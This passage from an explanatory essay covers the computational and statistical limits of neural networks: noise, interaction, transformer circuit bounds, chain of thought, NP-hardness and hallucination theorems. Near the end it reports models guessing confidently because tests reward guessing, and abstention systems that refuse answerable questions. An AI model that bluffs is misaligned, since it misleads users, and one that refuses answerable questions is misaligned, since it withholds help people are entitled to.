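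A biased coin can also add computing power if no Turing machine can calculate its probability of heads, a case the 1956 theorem excludes. A machine can estimate the digits of that probability by flipping the coin many times, but each extra binary digit takes about four times as many flips, so ten digits take roughly a million. Cabessa and Strozecki therefore describe the gain as equivalent to giving a machine a string of helpful bits whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. As with the weight, the digits help only if they encode answers to a question someone wants answered. A coin or weight chosen at random almost certainly has an uncomputable value, but its digits are no more useful than ordinary coin flips.

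The usual reply to Siegelmann and Sontag is that physical quantities are noisy. Suppose noise can shift a value between 0 and 1 by up to 0.001 in either direction. Only about 500 levels can then be distinguished reliably, so the value holds about nine bits, and noise makes all later digits unreadable. A network with a fixed number of such units has only finitely many distinguishable states. It is therefore at most a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, which cannot check whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long text has a partner. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a general theorem of this kind in the 1990s, and Cabessa and Strozecki note that analog noise can reduce a network's power to that of finite automata "or even below".

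The weights of a digital network contain no such infinite string. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values. A model with a trillion of these weights holds 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, which a Turing machine could store on its tape. There are proofs that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do whatever a Turing machine can do, but these proofs have to assume some unlimited resource, such as endless room for intermediate text. Even with that resource, the networks can't compute anything a Turing machine can't.

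None of this rules out uncomputable quantities in nature. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz report the logician Georg Kreisel's view that it is an open question whether any natural phenomenon leads to an uncomputable number. If one did, an analog device might in principle exploit it, but someone would still have to measure the number despite noise and learn which questions its digits could be used to answer. A network on a digital chip would benefit only if the chip received those measurements from outside.

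### Interaction

The third argument is based on interaction with the outside world. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, the engineer Edward Lee (2022) points out that a Turing machine has all its input at the start and gives its output at the end, so nothing it does in between can change its input. Lee argues that systems which act, observe the result and adjust can do things that no computation of this kind can. He describes deep neural networks as "both interactive and not fundamentally algorithmic".

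One of his examples is cruise control. An interactive device measures the car's speed, opens the throttle if the car is too slow and closes it if the car is too fast. Without interaction, a program would have to calculate every throttle setting before the journey. A two-hour drive with ten settings a second would require 72,000 settings, and the program would need data on every hill on the route and the weight of every passenger.

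The comparison shows that feedback is useful, but the two designs have different information. At any moment, the cruise control has to calculate the next throttle setting from the measurements it has received. Lee concedes that this step is simple arithmetic, and a Turing machine with the same measurements could do it. The next measurement comes from the road and the car. Lee replies that arithmetic describes the system poorly, because the device and the car together produce a constant speed. That is a fair point about description, but it doesn't enable the device to calculate anything a Turing machine cannot.

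The same separation works for any interactive system that runs on a digital computer. If a Turing machine could also simulate the environment, the whole exchange would be one long computation. For example, Lee stresses that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, learned by interaction, through millions of games. Its opponents in those games were also programs, so a Turing machine could have carried out the entire training.

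If a Turing machine could not simulate the environment, the environment might supply answers that the system could not have calculated. Turing studied a machine of this kind, which can consult an "oracle" that answers questions no ordinary machine can. A chatbot connected to an oracle for the halting problem would correctly answer whether any ordinary program halts, but that ability would come from the oracle, not the chatbot.

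Lee's strongest-looking example concerns networks of programs that send each other data and store it in queues until the receiver is ready. No Turing machine can tell, for every such network, whether it could run forever with limited memory, so the problem is undecidable. In 1995 Lee's student Thomas Parks found a way to run any such network in limited memory whenever this is possible. His method starts with short queues and lengthens one only when the network gets stuck for lack of space.

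Lee says that, strictly speaking, Parks's method solves "a different but related problem". It runs the network but does not determine whether the network's memory needs have stopped growing, because however long the network has run, another queue may still have to grow later. Similarly, in the halting problem, it is easy to run a program but hard to know that it will never stop. Parks's method is useful because an engineer often needs only to run the network. It is also an ordinary algorithm, and Lee acknowledges that each of its decisions is a standard computation.

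A separate argument holds that deep networks are not fundamentally algorithmic. Lee says that AlphaGo's program contains no step-by-step reasoning about Go, and that its skill lies in the numbers that training produced. This may well be right about how the system plays, but the halting theorem applies at whatever level the system is described. Lee also expects future networks to run on hardware that hardly resembles a computer, such as a bundle of carbon nanotubes. Such hardware would be analog and therefore subject to noise.

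Interaction does remove a different limit, one on what a system can find out. Lee illustrates this with two versions of a small device that passes on the first two numbers it receives. One version passes on each number as soon as it arrives, while the other waits until it has both. Computer scientists J. Dean Brock and William Ackerman placed each version in a larger system that mixes two streams of numbers in an arbitrary order, and showed that someone who sees only the numbers going in and coming out cannot tell the versions apart. Feeding the output back into the system, with 1 added to each number, reveals the difference. If the system starts with a 5 that it repeats once, the waiting version can produce only 5, 5. The other version can also produce 5, 6, because its first 5 comes back as a 6 before it has passed on a second number.

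Medical trials work on the same principle. If women are more likely both to take a drug and to recover without it, records of who took the drug and who recovered can make a useless drug look effective. Researchers avoid this by choosing at random who gets the drug. A program can pick the patients, receive the results and calculate the drug's effect, all by ordinary computation. This counts against Lee's conclusion that a Turing computation cannot reason about causes because it cannot test its assumptions by acting. The program needed the trial for its data, which it could get only by having someone give the drug to some patients and not to others.

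## Limits of computing time: transformers, heuristics and hard problems

A Turing machine may be able to do a task but need longer than anyone can wait. The *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, has a tighter limit because it does the same number of rounds of calculation before each word it writes, however hard the question is. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which takes extra time. Other problems seem to take too long on any computer. The usual defence of learned systems on these problems is that good guesses are enough in practice.

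### One pass through a transformer

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* compares each token with the others, or only with the earlier ones, and uses the results to compute a weighted average of information from those tokens. It adds this average to the token's own list, and a small network then processes each list separately. A *pass* is one run through all the layers, which produces the probabilities for the next token. A model has the same number of layers for a prompt of ten words as for one of 10,000.

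Theorists compare a pass with a *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures time because gates on the same level can work at the same time, but each level needs the outputs of the one before.

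Two classes of problems matter here:

- **TC<sup>0</sup>** contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The gates may have any number of inputs and include majority gates, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, note that multiplication, division and sorting all belong to this class.
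- **NC<sup>1</sup>** contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Their number of gates may also grow only polynomially, but each gate has a limited number of inputs, such as two, and there are no majority gates.

Doubling the input's length adds a few levels to an NC<sup>1</sup> circuit and none to a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>.

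In a survey of the field, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a single pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. The argument replaces the network with gates, one part at a time:

1. The proof assumes that the numbers in the network have at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens. Circuits of a fixed depth can add or multiply two such numbers.
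2. Attention makes all its comparisons side by side, so more tokens require more gates but no more levels.
3. Averaging over all the tokens means adding up *n* numbers. AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this in a fixed depth, but majority gates can.
4. The small network treats every token separately, which again takes a fixed depth.
5. Each layer therefore needs a fixed number of levels. If it needs 50, a network with 100 layers needs 5,000, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million.

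A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Training changes the weights but adds no layers, so the result applies to every network that training could produce. It doesn't depend on any assumptions about rules, axioms or goals.

A single pass is weaker still if its numbers have a fixed size, because circuits without majority gates can then simulate it. Such circuits provably cannot determine, for inputs of every length, whether a string contains more ones than zeros.

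### A ball under one of five cups

Suppose a ball is under the third of five cups, and a magician swaps the cups in positions 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 3. After the successive swaps, the ball is in positions 5, 5, 2, 4, 4, 1, 5 and 5. Tracking it this way takes eight steps, each of which depends on the one before.

Working in parallel is faster. One can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until only one remains. In the table, 21543 means that the cup in place 1 goes to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 1, the cup in place 3 to place 5, and so on.

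| Round | Combined rearrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21543, 15324, 32415, 53241 |
| 2 | 51423, 23451 |
| 3 | 12534 |

The third digit of the last entry is 5, so a ball that starts in place 3 ends in place 5. Eight swaps take three rounds and a million take 20, which is why the task is in NC<sup>1</sup>. The task would be in TC<sup>0</sup> only if it took the same number of levels for lists of any length.

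Majority gates are good at counting, which is enough for some tasks. To tell whether a coin is heads up after many flips, one only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd. With the cups, the order of the swaps also matters. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is *complete* for NC<sup>1</sup>. This means if circuits in TC<sup>0</sup> could do it, they could solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. Most researchers believe they cannot, and if they are right, no transformer can track the cups through lists of swaps of every length in a single pass.

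This limit concerns arbitrarily long lists. A network with 100 layers that used four layers per round could combine 2<sup>25</sup> swaps, or about 33 million, if training found the right weights. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024, without relying on any conjecture, that a single pass through a transformer with a given number of layers fails at a task with that many dependent steps if the prompt is long enough. This bound is even further from practice. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for a model with 28 layers, the number of tokens in the prompt would need to have more than 10<sup>34</sup> digits.

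### What a chain of thought adds

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer and can read back. In the cup problem, it could be the list 5, 5, 2, 4, 4, 1, 5, 5. The model can easily work out each number in one pass because it needs only the previous number and the next swap. Each new token requires another pass, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the text.

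Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results on how much this helps. They hold for somewhat different idealised versions of attention.

| Length of the chain of thought, for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem a Turing machine solves in time proportional to *n*, and none that needs much more than *n*<sup>2</sup> |
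| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can solve |

In the proofs for long chains, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, and each token records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer has no tape, so it must compute which symbol the machine is now reading. It adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol written then. For example, if the machine has moved right, right and left, it is one cell to the right of its start. It was last there after its first move, so it is now reading the symbol it wrote on that visit.

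Chains of thought also make a large difference in practice. Kurtulush tested three small models from 2024, first with very little room to write out their working and then with plenty. One model's accuracy rose from 23 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but was 90.5 per cent both times on ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions. This pattern fits the theory but is not strictly predicted by it. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps and the models have 28 to 64 layers, so no theorem rules out a correct answer without written steps.

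Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) that transformers can solve more and more problems as their chains of thought are allowed to grow, once the chains are at least as long as the input. For example, a model that may write *n*<sup>1.01</sup> tokens on an input of length *n* can solve some problem that no model can solve with any fixed multiple of *n* tokens. For longer chains too, any increase in the exponent, however small, makes more problems solvable.

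The proof starts from an old theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Turing machines and transformers can imitate each other, but with some loss of speed, so the theorem carries over in a weaker form, which shows only that *n*<sup>9</sup> tokens solve more problems than *n* tokens do. To prove the same for smaller increases, Le and colleagues add blanks to the input. Suppose a question of 100 symbols takes 10,000 tokens, which is *n*<sup>2</sup>. With 900 blanks added, the question has 1,000 symbols, and the same 10,000 tokens are only *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. Adding blanks therefore converts a claim about one token budget into a claim about another. If *n*<sup>1.01</sup> tokens were no better than *n*, then *n*<sup>1.02</sup> would be no better than *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, and so on up to *n*<sup>9</sup>, which contradicts the weaker result.

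The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture. It also implies that chains of thought add computational power, because a model with *n* tokens can do anything it could do in one pass. The proof does not identify a practical problem that needs the extra tokens or show that the cups problem needs any.

### Whether one transformer can do everything

The last line of the table is disputed. Most proofs of it let the numbers inside the network gain digits as the text gets longer. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that such proofs describe a series of networks, one for each input length, while people use a single network for every input.

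A single network that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits provably cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. One reason is rounding. A network that spreads its attention evenly over 100,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.00001, which rounds to zero if the network keeps only four decimal places.

Unlimited numerical precision removes rounding errors, but Qiao and colleagues show that the effect of changing one earlier token still shrinks almost in proportion to the length of the text. Changing one digit can change the result of a long sum, so beyond some length the network cannot score the right next token above the alternatives by any fixed margin. A network that always picks the highest-scoring token needs no such margin. For these networks, they prove that training has zero probability of producing one that can imitate most practically relevant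 Turing machines, provided that its final weights follow a continuous probability distribution and that there are few acceptable ways to write out the working. They leave open what is possible without these conditions.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion. They construct a network with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision that can imitate any given Turing machine if it is allowed to write enough text. The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of attention. Qiao and colleagues analyse the kind language models normally use, which gives every visible token some weight. In Li and Wang's network, each unit of attention picks out exactly one earlier token at a set distance, so attention is not diluted. These distances depend on how much memory the task requires, so part of the design still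 changes with the size of the task.

The dispute matters less for systems that keep their working outside the text. Qiao and colleagues prove that an *agent*, here a program that calls a transformer repeatedly and stores the results in a memory, can imitate any Turing machine, even if the transformer calculates with a fixed number of digits. They also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. Each model either wrote its working and answer in a single response or acted as part of an agent, choosing and calculating one operation at a time while a simple program put each result back into the expression. With 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. On short expressions they sometimes did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The experiment shows that a simple external memory can help, but 30 operations are far too few to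 test a theorem about unlimited lengths.

### Problems longer than those in training

A network trains on examples of limited length but has to learn a method that also works on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, studied an idealised form of training and found that this requirement removes much of the benefit of a chain of thought. With a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, the methods that reliably carry over to longer inputs solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the same class as for a single pass. These methods therefore cannot track the cups if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ.

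The difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. Kraus and colleagues propose giving each position its own label, or *signpost*, and recording each change, such as "was 0, now 1", instead of just the new value. The network can then work out the current value by counting. If an entry has changed to 1 three times and away from 1 twice, it is 1 now. They prove that with both remedies, and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, chains of thought can carry over to longer inputs for anything a Turing machine can compute.

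Small networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 items and tested on sequences of up to 60. In the task of telling whether the number of ones was odd or even, an ordinary chain of thought failed on sequences longer than those in training, while one that recorded changes worked up to 60. In the task of tracking five objects, signposts alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes extended it further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

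Huang and colleagues found a similar limit using a different method. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to track rearrangements of five objects step by step, but only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. When the network trains on its own solutions at one length, it becomes able to solve problems twice as long, so five rounds take it from length 4 to length 128. Kraus and colleagues point out that this setting, too, relies on a growing supply of labels.

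### What depends on TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> being different

Researchers have proved that a single pass stays within TC<sup>0</sup> and that longer chains of thought solve more problems, but they have only conjectured that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>. Any claim that a single pass cannot track five cups, or evaluate every long formula made of "and", "or" and "not", depends on this conjecture. If the classes were equal, some circuit of a fixed depth could do these tasks, and so could a transformer whose lists of numbers could grow with the input.

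The web page *TC0 wires* lists the question as open in August 2026. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that circuits of this type with depth *d* need at least about *n*<sup>1 + *c*<sup>−*d*</sup></sup> connections to tell whether *n* bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, where *c* is roughly 2.41. For a million inputs and a depth of ten, the bound is only about 0.2 per cent more connections than inputs. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that the two classes are different if a bound of the same form holds for every *c* above 1 on an NC<sup>1</sup>-complete task, such as tracking the cups.

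AI systems have since proved other lower bounds for circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proof from November 2026 that circuits that check whether all items in a list are different must grow faster than in proportion to the list. This does not separate TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup>, because a fixed-depth circuit can do the check by comparing all pairs at once. As of early December 2026, whether the two classes differ still seems to be an open question.

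### Hard problems and good heuristics

Many practical problems in scheduling, routing and design belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, with conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Checking one setting is easy, but 100 switches have about 10<sup>30</sup> settings. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nearly all theorists believe that no such method exists, which means that P ≠ NP.

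People often reply that learned systems don't need such a method because they use heuristics, which usually work but come without a guarantee. This is partly right. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that today's tools can often solve, or come close to solving, many practical cases of NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. He now treats NP-completeness as "a starting point to try other approaches", not a reason to give up.

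Heuristics can often solve NP-hard problems in practice because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical inputs usually have structure that a program can exploit. A Sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9<sup>50</sup> possible fillings, but each digit rules out many others, so people can solve the puzzle by hand. The theorem concerns methods that are right on every input and always finish in polynomial time. A heuristic gives up one or the other, so it does not contradict the theorem. The loss of that guarantee matters most when someone else chooses the input. Cipher designers, for example, deliberately create problems on which known heuristics fail.

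None of this is special to neural networks, since most of the tools Fortnow has in mind are conventional programs. But a trained network has the unusual advantage that its weights store the results of an enormous amount of earlier computation. Complexity theorists can model this with a separate circuit for each input length, because they do not count the work of designing the circuits. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow says that advances in AI have convinced him that such circuits matter much more than he used to think. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no small circuits, but this is a further conjecture that a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself establish.

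Another way to avoid an NP-hard problem is to accept a solution that is nearly as good as the best. In the problem called Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. Flipping a coin for each person separates half the rival pairs on average. A method from the 1990s called semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number.

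The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P = NP. It is about puzzles in which each condition links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the conditions can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one unknown and following the links. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the conditions can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can.

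OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson explains that this makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a range of optimisation problems. OpenAI's system also found proofs for Max Cut and similar problems that do not rely on the conjecture. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee 88 per cent of the best division into teams. Unless P = NP, no deterministic program, learned or not, can reach 88 per cent on every input in polynomial time, although a learned system may reach 99 per cent on the rivalries that people ask about.

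### A conjectured limit that turned out to be false

P ≠ NP means only that the time for 3-SAT grows faster than any polynomial. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the stronger *exponential time hypothesis*, that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of switches. If each extra switch multiplied the time by just 1.1, a hundred extra switches would multiply it by almost 14,000.

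On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). There is a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The discovery has no practical use so far. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every setting only when there are more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> switches, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the discovery also does not show that P = NP, because a quantity can grow more slowly than any exponential and still outgrow every polynomial.

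The effect on theory is larger. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in hundreds of papers about the difficulty of other problems, according to 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布* (2026), a Chinese news report. The affected results include a limit on transformers. Attention compares all pairs of tokens, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens involves up to 100 million comparisons. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved, assuming a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, that no method can approximate attention in substantially less than quadratic time when the numbers in the network are large enough. The stronger version implies the original, so it is false too, and the proof no longer establishes the limit. The limit may still be real, because refuting the premise does not provide a faster method, and someone may yet prove the limit from another premise.

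Confident conjectures can also be too optimistic about how fast a problem can be solved. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious method for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and many theorists were sure that the exponent could be reduced almost to 2. In November 2026 OpenAI's system proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion steps instead of the 100 million those theorists expected. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

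## Limits on what can be learned from data

A learned system usually has to work out its task from examples, and several theorems limit how well any learner can do this. These theorems are about learners, so a system does not escape them by having learned its behaviour.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* about learning yes-or-no functions from examples. If all functions are equally likely, every learner gives the right answer, on average, for exactly half of the inputs it has not seen.

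Three-bit inputs are enough to show why. There are 8 of them, from 000 to 111, and each can have the answer "yes" or "no", so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 functions. Suppose a learner has seen that 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the answer "no" and 100 has the answer "yes". Learner A guesses that the answer is "yes" whenever the first bit is 1, and so predicts "yes" for 101, 110 and 111. Learner B perversely predicts "no" for all three. Eight of the 256 functions fit the five examples, one for each way of answering the remaining inputs:

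| True answers for 101, 110, 111 | YYY | YYN | YNY | YNN | NYY | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's correct predictions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's correct predictions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both learners get 12 of the 24 answers right, or 50 per cent. Any other predictions give the same total, because the answer for each unseen input is "yes" in four of the functions and "no" in the other four. The same holds for any other answers to the five examples, so the average over all 256 functions is also 50 per cent.

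Learner A's preference for a short rule is an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some of the functions that fit the examples over others. The theorem shows that no bias is better than any other if every function is equally likely.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real tasks are very different from random ones. They measure the *Kolmogorov complexity* of data, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data can rarely be compressed much. At most one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

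A trained network can show that real data are simpler than random data. Storing a million yes-or-no labels normally takes a million bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 90 per cent, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 152,000 bits, plus the bits that describe the network. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much, so a network much smaller than the data will almost never predict them noticeably better than chance. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of image collections and of most of the data tables they tried, so those labels are extremely unlikely to be random.

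Researchers have also found that networks favour simple functions. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained networks with random weights favoured simple sequences. A type of network designed for images did well on tables of data from unrelated fields, such as airline delays, after the researchers arranged the figures as pictures.

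The theorem's assumption about the world fails here, but the theorem covers neural networks like any other learner. A bias towards simple functions therefore still misleads a learner wherever the truth has no simple pattern. No one can prove that future data will be as simple as past data, which is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction.

### Tasks built to defeat a model

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They use a *diagonal argument*, the same method that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses to construct a task on which every model on a list makes an error.

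In this version, the models and questions are numbered, and the correct answer to each question differs from the reply of every model with the same number or a lower one. If models 0, 1 and 2 answer question 2 with "7", "7" and "12", the correct answer might be "8". Model 2 is therefore wrong about question 2 and every later question. A program can find the correct answers by running the models, so the task is computable.

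Xu and colleagues' proof supports the conclusion that no model gets every computable task right, which is narrower than their own conclusion that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but point out that infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly then errs, on average, less than once in a million questions.

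Given enough correct data and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be, a suitable training method can provably bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired. Because the proof assumes no pattern in the answers, the no-free-lunch argument implies that the data must include nearly all the questions people are likely to ask. This is realistic only for common questions.

### Facts that appear only once

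Many facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and fellow researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often this kind of error must happen. The estimate depends on how often new text will mention a fact that is missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once in the data. Suppose some text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear once, so about 20 per cent of future birthday mentions should be of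 birthdays that the text does not contain. The number of facts the model saw once indicates how many others it never saw, but its errors need not be about the facts it saw once.

The theorem applies to *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Language models start out as *base models*, which developers train only to predict text, and this training tends to make them calibrated.

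Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibrated. Suppose there are 100 million examples, 20 per cent of them give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears only once in the data, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that produces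 a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The proof relies on a connection between making statements and judging them. Any language model can act as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, namely 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The argument then has four steps:

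1. Someone tests the judge on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are random false ones.
2. Suppose the judge accepts 5 per cent of the false statements. Each of these has more than the threshold probability, so together they make up at least 5 per cent of the model's own output.
3. Suppose the judge rejects 30 per cent of the true statements. A calibrated model's own output then also consists of about 30 per cent statements that the judge would reject. Few of these can be true, because each has a low probability and true statements are much rarer than false ones.
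4. The model's output is therefore false about 35 per cent of the time or more, which is twice the judge's error rate of 17.5 per cent.

For birthdays that are missing from the data, the judge cannot tell true dates from false ones, so its error rate is high.

This argument doesn't apply to every error models make. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which has rules, or for invented references, since most published articles appear many times in the data. These errors must have other causes, such as the model's limited size. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative if the training text is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

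### What abstention changes

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a model escapes some of the theorems but not others, depending on how each theorem defines failure.

| Result | Does it assume that the model always answers? | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem | Yes | Fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones |
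| Diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues | Yes | No false statements, but the task remains undone |
| Bound of Kalai and Vempala | It has no "I don't know" option | Outside the theorem |
| Bound of Kalai and colleagues | No | Fewer errors, but a model that abstains more often than its training text is no longer calibrated |

A program can avoid all errors on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, if it may abstain. It can run the given program for a million steps, answer "stops" if that program has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* proves that a program which always answers "stops" or "never stops" is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

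Abstention affects the bound of Kalai and colleagues through *δ*. Suppose the training text answers 90 per cent of birthday questions with a date and 10 per cent with "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" has a *δ* of 0.9, which makes the bound negative. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Their example of a system that never hallucinates answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, which makes it far less useful than a chatbot.

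Developers train a base model further to make it helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is 80 per cent sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. A model that is 95 per cent sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.5.

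Even an effective method of making models abstain when they lack evidence can make them refuse questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of one such system on three older OpenAI models, using 50 items. The models answered when they should have abstained in at most 4 per cent of cases, but two of the three refused 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. The test is too small to give precise rates.

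A model can also have only part of the information needed to answer a question. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked how talks between two countries ended, when its only information is that they were negotiating a trade agreement. A bare "I don't know" would leave out this information, and a detailed account of the final agreement would be invented. The model can mention the negotiations and indicate that it has no information about the outcome, though users may find this less satisfying.

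Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, a model's confidence in an answer is higher than its internal parts supplied. For example, if two parts each assign an answer 80 per cent confidence and the network adds their scores, the combined confidence is about 94 per cent. This is justified if the parts have independent evidence, but too high if they rely on the same evidence. The theorem does not show that the answer is false, or that every model must have this problem on every question.

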